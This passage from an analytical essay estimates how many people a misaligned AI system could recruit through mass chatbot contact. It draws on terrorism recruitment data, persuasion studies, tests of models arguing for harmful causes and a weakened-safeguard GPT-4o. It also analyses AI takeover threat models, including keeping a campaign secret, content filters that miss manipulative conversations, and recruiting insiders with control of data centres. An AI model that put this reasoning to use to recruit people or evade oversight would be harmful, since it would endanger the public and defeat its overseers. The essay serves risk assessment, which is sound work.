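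Nobody in the study was at risk of radicalisation, and Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that little data connects such conversations with real-world action. A high score means analysts judged an answer dangerous, but it doesn't measure how likely a reader would be to act on it.

### Will models argue for harmful causes?

FAR.AI tested whether a model will argue for a harmful cause when someone instructs it to, which is closer to deliberate recruitment. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) wrote 600 statements for *It's the Thought that Counts*, ranging from harmless opinions to calls for serious crimes. The tested model had to argue for each statement to a second model playing a sceptical person. A third model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade, and agreed with human judges 84% of the time.

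Most models would argue for conspiracy theories. They differed much more on the 100 statements in the most harmful category. GPT-4o tried to persuade the simulated person on 59 of them, although it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried on roughly 30%, while several other models refused almost every time. After the researchers retrained GPT-4o to weaken its safeguards, it almost never refused.

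The later paper *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade less than 10% of the time on the most harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of them. Its attempt rate was about 90% when set to low reasoning and 25% when set to high. Companies have since released newer models, and results for earlier versions of Gemini rose and fell unpredictably, so these figures may be a poor guide to current models.

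Willingness to persuade is also different from success at persuading. Suppose one model always agrees to argue for violence and convinces one person in a million, while another agrees 10% of the time and convinces one in 10,000 of the people it tries to persuade. In a million conversations, the first would gain one recruit and the second ten.

A recruiter can also choose which model to use, so the average refusal rate matters less than whether at least one capable model will comply. The test measures whether a model obeys an instruction, so it is more relevant to a human group using AI than to an AI system that decides to recruit people for its own purposes.

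### Why simulated targets are not people

Some researchers measure persuasion on simulated people to avoid the ethical problems of experimenting on real ones. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model 3,309 personas based on respondents to an American social survey. A second copy of the model tried to make each persona's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns. Strengthening a belief already important to the persona worked better than promoting an unimportant one.

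This fits the real cases, in which chatbots mostly reinforced existing beliefs, but the simulation is poor evidence about people. Persuasion made the personas more willing to go to war even for unimportant beliefs, such as the idea that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. The model only had to choose a number on a scale, without risking death or prison as a real person would. The 3,309 personas were also the same model with different descriptions, so they probably shared its tendency to go along with whoever was talking to it.

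Seckin and colleagues present the study mainly as a warning about AI agents influencing each other, and simulated targets suit that purpose. FAR.AI's test also uses a simulated person, but it scores only the persuading model's messages. In a plain-language account, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal and colleagues explain that they chose to score only these messages because simulations cannot reliably model human beliefs.

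### Where AI could enter the process

*Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (Kunst et al., 2026) divides radicalisation into four stages: exposure, reinforcement, group integration and violent action. During exposure, recommendation systems show people extreme content because it holds their attention. During reinforcement, personalised content strengthens their beliefs, and large numbers of fake accounts can make those beliefs look popular. During group integration, other extremists, AI companions and automated accounts give them a sense of belonging.

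The Sydney teenager's account partly fits this sequence, since he first saw extremist content on TikTok and later used AI to plan. But the framework is a synthesis of earlier research and includes no estimate of how many people move from one stage to the next. The evidence for the first stage is also mixed, because the YouTube experiments described earlier found that extreme recommendations had little radicalising effect. People can also skip stages, as McCauley and Moskalenko argued about earlier models.

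Yeo is more concerned about AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out a series of tasks using other software. An agent could search for vulnerable people, approach them through invented identities and keep up a personal conversation with each. Yeo argues that current models are persuasive enough and lack only the ability to make credible first contact, which depends on access to social media accounts. He proposes banning AI agents from contacting people uninvited and requiring platforms to link each account to a human.

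Yeo's argument is a forecast, and he writes that there is no evidence of organised use of chatbots for radicalisation. The Northumberland case might be an exception if AI did write the bot's messages, but the boy seems to have approached The Base himself. An agent that contacted strangers would lose the advantage of self-selection, and most people might ignore it. Yeo's proposed ban would do little to stop a hostile AI system that already ran a popular chatbot, because users would start the conversations themselves.

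## How many operatives could large-scale AI contact produce?

Suppose an AI system tries to recruit 100 million people through conversation, perhaps a tenth of those who use chatbots. The number who act for it would be 100 million multiplied by the conversion yield. The table shows this number for three yields, with the past records closest to each.

| Assumed yield | People who act | Records with a similar yield |
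|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | People IS recruited online, per inhabitant of Germany, Britain or the EU (0.3 to 2.1 per million) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | Everyone who joined IS or similar groups, per inhabitant of Britain or the EU (8 to 13 per million) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | Britons who joined IS, per viewer of its hostage videos (68 to 850 per million); killers per person who had posted on Stormfront (31 to 62 per million) |

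At the American rate for people IS recruited online (0.02 to 0.08 per million), 100 million contacts would produce between two and eight people. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the true yield could lie outside that range. Nobody has measured the yield of an AI recruiter, and the records used here all come from movements whose cause existed before the recruiter did. The records also cover several years, so they are a poor guide to a month-long campaign.

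Few people would already be planning to act for an AI system with an unfamiliar aim, so the attributable yield is the better guide. An attributable share of 10% to 50% would reduce the middle row from 1,000 people to between 100 and 500. The bottom row is based on people who had chosen to join a racist forum or who could move to IS-governed territory, and neither group resembles the general public using a chatbot. For acts that require real sacrifice, a yield of one in a million is therefore easier to defend than one in 10,000.

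### How many recruits would be useful?

A recruiter needs people who can do a task, go through with it and not get caught by the police. The next table applies a discount for each of these requirements to a difficult illegal task and to a simple one.

| | Difficult task | Simple task |
|---|---|---|
| Able to do it | 5% | 100% |
| Complete it | 12% | 81% |
| Avoid arrest afterwards | 50% | 50% |
| Share remaining | 0.3% | about 40% |
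| Remaining from 100 recruits | 0.3 | 40 |
| Remaining from 1,000 recruits | 3 | 400 |
| Remaining from 10,000 recruits | 30 | 4,000 |

The 5% is the share of offenders radicalised online in England and Wales whom staff rated highly capable, and it represents one or two people. The 12% is the completion rate for jihadists who radicalised mostly online, and the 81% is the completion rate for incidents in the first European dataset on Russian sabotage. Both rates already account for arrests that prevented the act. The 50% is an assumption. Dragonfly's figures imply between 33 and 89 arrests per 100 Russian-linked incidents, depending on the region of Europe.

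These discounts are too large for some of the yields. The Britons who joined IS had already reached Syria or Iraq, so discounting them again for failed attempts counts the same losses twice. Capable people are also more likely to finish a task and escape, so multiplying the three shares understates how many remain.

Still, the share remaining is about 135 times as high for the simple task as for the difficult one, while the highest assumed yield is 100 times the lowest. So the choice of task affects the number of operatives at least as much as the yield does. An easier task would probably also raise the yield.

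### Conversation, patience and disguise

In the hypothetical audience of ten million described earlier, only a tenth of interested people had contact with a recruiter. An AI system could talk to all of them, which would raise the yield at most tenfold. The gain would probably be smaller, because human recruiters presumably gave their time to the most promising people.

There is good evidence that talking to an AI persuades people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI systems' average. When participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with under 7 pence for talking to a professional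 canvasser.

But much of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, which don't raise a conversion yield. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher than with the canvassers. The effects also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A recruiter whose operatives had to act much later would need to keep talking to them, which an AI system could do cheaply if they kept replying.

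An AI system that pretended to be human would lose some of its advantage. The unrestricted systems wrote almost 300 words per message and replied within a second. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it only matched debaters who had trained against it.

A small experiment suggests that a disguised AI can win trust. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people chatted for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that both were human. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) to do what it asked, compared with 18% (about four) for the human. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, and the participants had volunteered for a study.

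The fraud that Gressel and colleagues were investigating is better evidence that patient persuasion works. Criminals befriend or court strangers by text message for weeks, then persuade them to put money into fake investments. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and gaining their trust, which an AI system could do. However, the victims expect love or profit, whereas a recruiter who asks someone to risk prison has to overcome a fear that the fraudster can avoid raising.

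### Money and small tasks

Paying people avoids much of this difficulty. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical or online tasks. On one day in February 2026, the site listed 303 tasks with a median payment of $25, and these had attracted 50,953 applications. The paper's breakdown implies that employers had filled only 295 of the 12,049 places on offer, so a shortage of willing workers did not limit hiring.

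Not all of the employers were AI systems. Only a third of the tasks came through channels designed for software, and a person could have been behind any of those. But the site labelled almost every employer as human, including those using the software channels, so workers couldn't reliably tell which employers were AI systems.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent gains every physical ability of the people it hires. That is right in principle, but the 50,953 applications do not show how many workers would knowingly break the law. One person can also apply for many tasks, so there were fewer applicants than applications.

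Someone might, however, rent a server or collect a parcel without suspecting anything. Yields from terrorist recruitment can't be used to estimate how many people would accept paid work that looks ordinary. As with Russia's recruits, the number would depend mainly on how many jobs the recruiter offered and how much it could pay.

### A recruiter without a cause or a community

An AI system recruiting for anything that requires commitment would lack two things that helped IS: recruits who already knew other extremists, and a cause that many of them already supported.

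In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI mostly persuaded people who already agreed with a petition to sign it, which suggests how much an existing cause matters. The first experiment also tested effort by letting participants click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. The conversation had a large effect on signing but added an average of only 2.3 clicks, and even that small effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. Clicks and signatures are hard to compare, but a large effect on an easy act does not guarantee a large effect on a tedious one.

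Better technique might not help much. In the second experiment, eight persuasion strategies raised signing by 16 to 24 percentage points, a narrow range given how much their effects on attitudes differed.

Some people might act out of attachment to the AI itself. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of emotional reliance on AI and 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs*. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people. At the 0.15% rate, 150,000 of every 100 million users would show signs of reliance.

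That is 15 times the number of recruits in the highest row of the first table, but people who rely on a chatbot aren't necessarily willing to commit a crime for it. If one in 1,000 of them acted, there would be 150 recruits, close to the lowest row. The percentages also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real chatbot conversations, found that chatbots distorted users' view of reality mostly by agreeing too readily with what users already believed. In the most common pattern, users sought out the distortions and built on them. This fits most of the violent cases in the previous section, and it suggests that giving people a new aim would be harder than reinforcing one they already have.

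### How persuasive would an AI system need to be?

Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that AI systems with roughly human abilities could be dangerous because there would be so many of them. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year, enough for several copies to work on each of 100 million people. But people would not have more attention to give because there were more copies, and they could ignore the extra messages.

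*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives a different reason why ordinary persuasion could be enough. In its example, a politician's AI adviser has been right many times and then falsely accuses a colleague. The politician has good reason to believe the accusation, because ignoring the adviser has led to bad outcomes before. The essay argues that attempts by others to expose the lie might fail, because people often keep false beliefs after hearing corrections and the AI might choose which corrections the politician sees.

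This argument is plausible but depends on strong assumptions. The AI must be trying to deceive people, safeguards must be absent or ineffective, and rival AI systems must fail to expose it, though the essay acknowledges that they might succeed. The scenario is also quite unlike terrorist recruitment because the politician never decides to join anything, so a low yield for IS is weak evidence against the argument.

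*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* imagines an AI system building a mass movement instead. It suggests, without citing evidence, that 25% to 30% of the public readily adopt fanatical new beliefs. Even if the figure were right, it would describe people at the top of the opinion pyramid, very few of whom act. The essay concedes that its scenario needs a long period in which one AI system is skilled enough to shape a society but unable to take control by force.

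There are also reasons to doubt that success in experiments would carry over to ordinary online contact. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that platforms can require users to prove who they are, and that people have limited attention and settled opinions. Its participants were paid to hold conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes. It also considers whether people might dismiss arguments they know come from AI, though labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

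Societies also adapt, as European governments did when they stopped letting would-be fighters leave for Syria. A slow AI campaign would probably provoke a response too.

The two sides are partly discussing different acts. Modest skill could well be enough to influence someone who already trusts the AI, or to hire someone for a harmless-looking job. It is much more doubtful that modest skill could persuade strangers to make a serious sacrifice.

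### Would choosing targets help?

An AI system might try to identify likely recruits before approaching them. This is difficult when they are as rare as terrorists. Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, puts the rate in Western countries at about three new jihadist terrorists per 100 million people a year. In an earlier book, he counted 220 people involved in 66 plots between 2002 and 2012, among roughly 700 million inhabitants (The Intercept, 2017). The rate is far below the yields for IS because it covers attacks in the West, not travel to a war, and mostly predates IS's caliphate.

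Imagine a test that correctly identifies 99% of future terrorists and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Applied to 100 million people, it gives:

true cases flagged = 99% × 3 ≈ 3

others flagged = 1% × 99,999,997 ≈ 1,000,000

A person flagged by the test has about a one in 340,000 chance of being a future terrorist, compared with one in 33 million for a randomly chosen person. The test improves the odds about a hundredfold, but almost everyone it flags is harmless.

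Sageman used a similar example in the *Expert Report of Marc Sageman* (2023), written for a lawsuit over the screening of immigrants to the United States. He added that such accuracy is almost unheard of in the social sciences and that, to his knowledge, nobody had devised a profile that reliably predicts terrorism. He made an exception for a few behaviours shortly before an attack, such as acquiring explosives, but these would not help find people who have not yet been recruited.

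Profiles fail partly because supposed warning signs are common. For *The Base Rate Study*, Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,108 people aged 18 to 50 in Britain, the United States and western Europe, and compared them with 125 lone-actor terrorists. They asked 706 of the respondents the most sensitive questions directly.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Engaged with an extremist group's propaganda | 19.6% |
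| Expressed a desire to hurt others | 12.8% |
| Interacted with extremists online | 10.9% |
| Interacted with extremists face to face | 7.2% |
| Searched online for extremist material | 7.1% |
| Held extremist views | 4.3% |

Selecting people who had engaged with extremist propaganda would leave about 20 million out of 100 million. Even if that group included every future terrorist, the rate of future terrorists in it would be only five times the rate in the whole population.

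The terrorists were more likely to have criminal convictions, a diagnosed mental disorder or contact with extremists. The general sample reported more recent sources of stress, an average of 5.3 compared with 3.2 for the terrorists. That difference may be misleading, because respondents described their own lives, while the information on terrorists came from court records and press reports, which rarely include a broken promise or a minor quarrel. Clemmow and colleagues found no single factor that separated the two groups.

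The respondents came from a paid survey panel, so the percentages may not hold for the public. Clemmow and colleagues also tried a method that hides individual answers. Some respondents saw a list of harmless statements, others saw the same list plus a sensitive one, and everyone reported only how many applied to them. The difference between the two groups' averages should show how common the sensitive behaviour is. The estimate for online contact with extremists was minus 40%, which is impossible, so they relied on the answers to direct questions.

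False positives are less of a problem for a recruiter than for the police. Police who followed up a million false alarms would have no time for anything else and would harm innocent people, while an AI system would waste only a conversation on each. Selection is also more useful when the outcome is more common. If one person in 10,000 would act, about one in 100 of those selected by the same imaginary test would act.

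But selection raises the yield per contact without increasing the number of people who would act. If three people in 100 million would act, an AI system that contacted everyone would find all three, and one that contacted only the million flagged people would find at most three. The main benefit of selection would be secrecy, because fewer people would know about the campaign.

### Could the campaign stay secret?

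Suppose one contact in 10,000 reports the approach to the police, a journalist or the company that runs the AI. If people decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is:

chance of no report = (1 − 1/10,000)^contacts

| People contacted | Expected reports | Chance of no report |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 million | 100 | effectively zero |
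| 100 million | 10,000 | effectively zero |

Dividing the yield by the reporting rate gives the number of recruits per report. A yield of one in 100,000 would mean one recruit for every ten reports, so someone would probably report the campaign before it recruited anybody. A yield of one in 10,000 would mean one recruit per report. Even the imaginary test, which cuts the number of contacts to a million, would produce an expected 100 reports.

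The reporting rate is an assumption, and people may not recognise an attempt to recruit them. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars, cites research in which participants rarely noticed manipulative turns in a conversation, although a well-timed warning made them less likely to comply. Even if only one contact in ten million reported the approach, 100 million contacts would produce ten reports, but the people who received these scattered reports might dismiss them as fraud, jokes or software faults.

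The company running the AI could check conversations for recruitment without waiting for complaints. This is a serious obstacle, but it could fail. Three widely used content filters detected none of the romance scam conversations that Gressel and colleagues tested, probably because friendly messages look harmless one at a time. The company would also have to act on what it detected, and OpenAI reportedly did not warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

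Publicity doesn't always end a campaign. Romance fraud is notorious, yet in four years criminals have laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through accounts linked to scams. Russia kept hiring saboteurs after journalists exposed its advertisements. Both the scammers and Russia's recruiters operate from places where the victims' police cannot easily reach them. An AI system running on a company's servers would be much more exposed, because the company could switch it off. Discovery would be less of a threat to an AI that already had computers nobody else controlled, but such an AI would also have less need for recruits to rent computers for it.

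### Do numbers matter more than access?

The number of recruits may matter less than what a few of them can do. Karnofsky suggests that a fairly modest amount of property, safe from shutdown, could house a very large population of AI systems. One or two ordinary people with money could rent it, so for that purpose it hardly matters whether there are 100 recruits or 10,000.

Karnofsky also mentions political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AI systems. Suppose 1,000 people worldwide could give an AI system something it badly needs, such as control of a large data centre. The table shows the chance of recruiting at least one of them if they are as likely as the general public to act.

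| Yield | Recruits from 100 million people | Chance of recruiting at least one of the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 10% |

Mass contact is therefore a poor way to reach people with rare access. Even a campaign that gained 1,000 recruits would have only a 1% chance of including one of them. They should also be harder to recruit than most people, because they have more to lose and colleagues may check their decisions. But many of them work with AI systems every day and have reason to trust the advice they get.

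An official who acts on false advice from an AI system counts as an operative here, even without agreeing to help. One such official could matter more than thousands of people doing odd jobs, and the likelihood of such a case cannot be estimated from a yield based on war volunteers. Large numbers would matter mainly if a plan needed many people at once, as a political movement does, or if the police kept arresting recruits and the AI system had to replace them.
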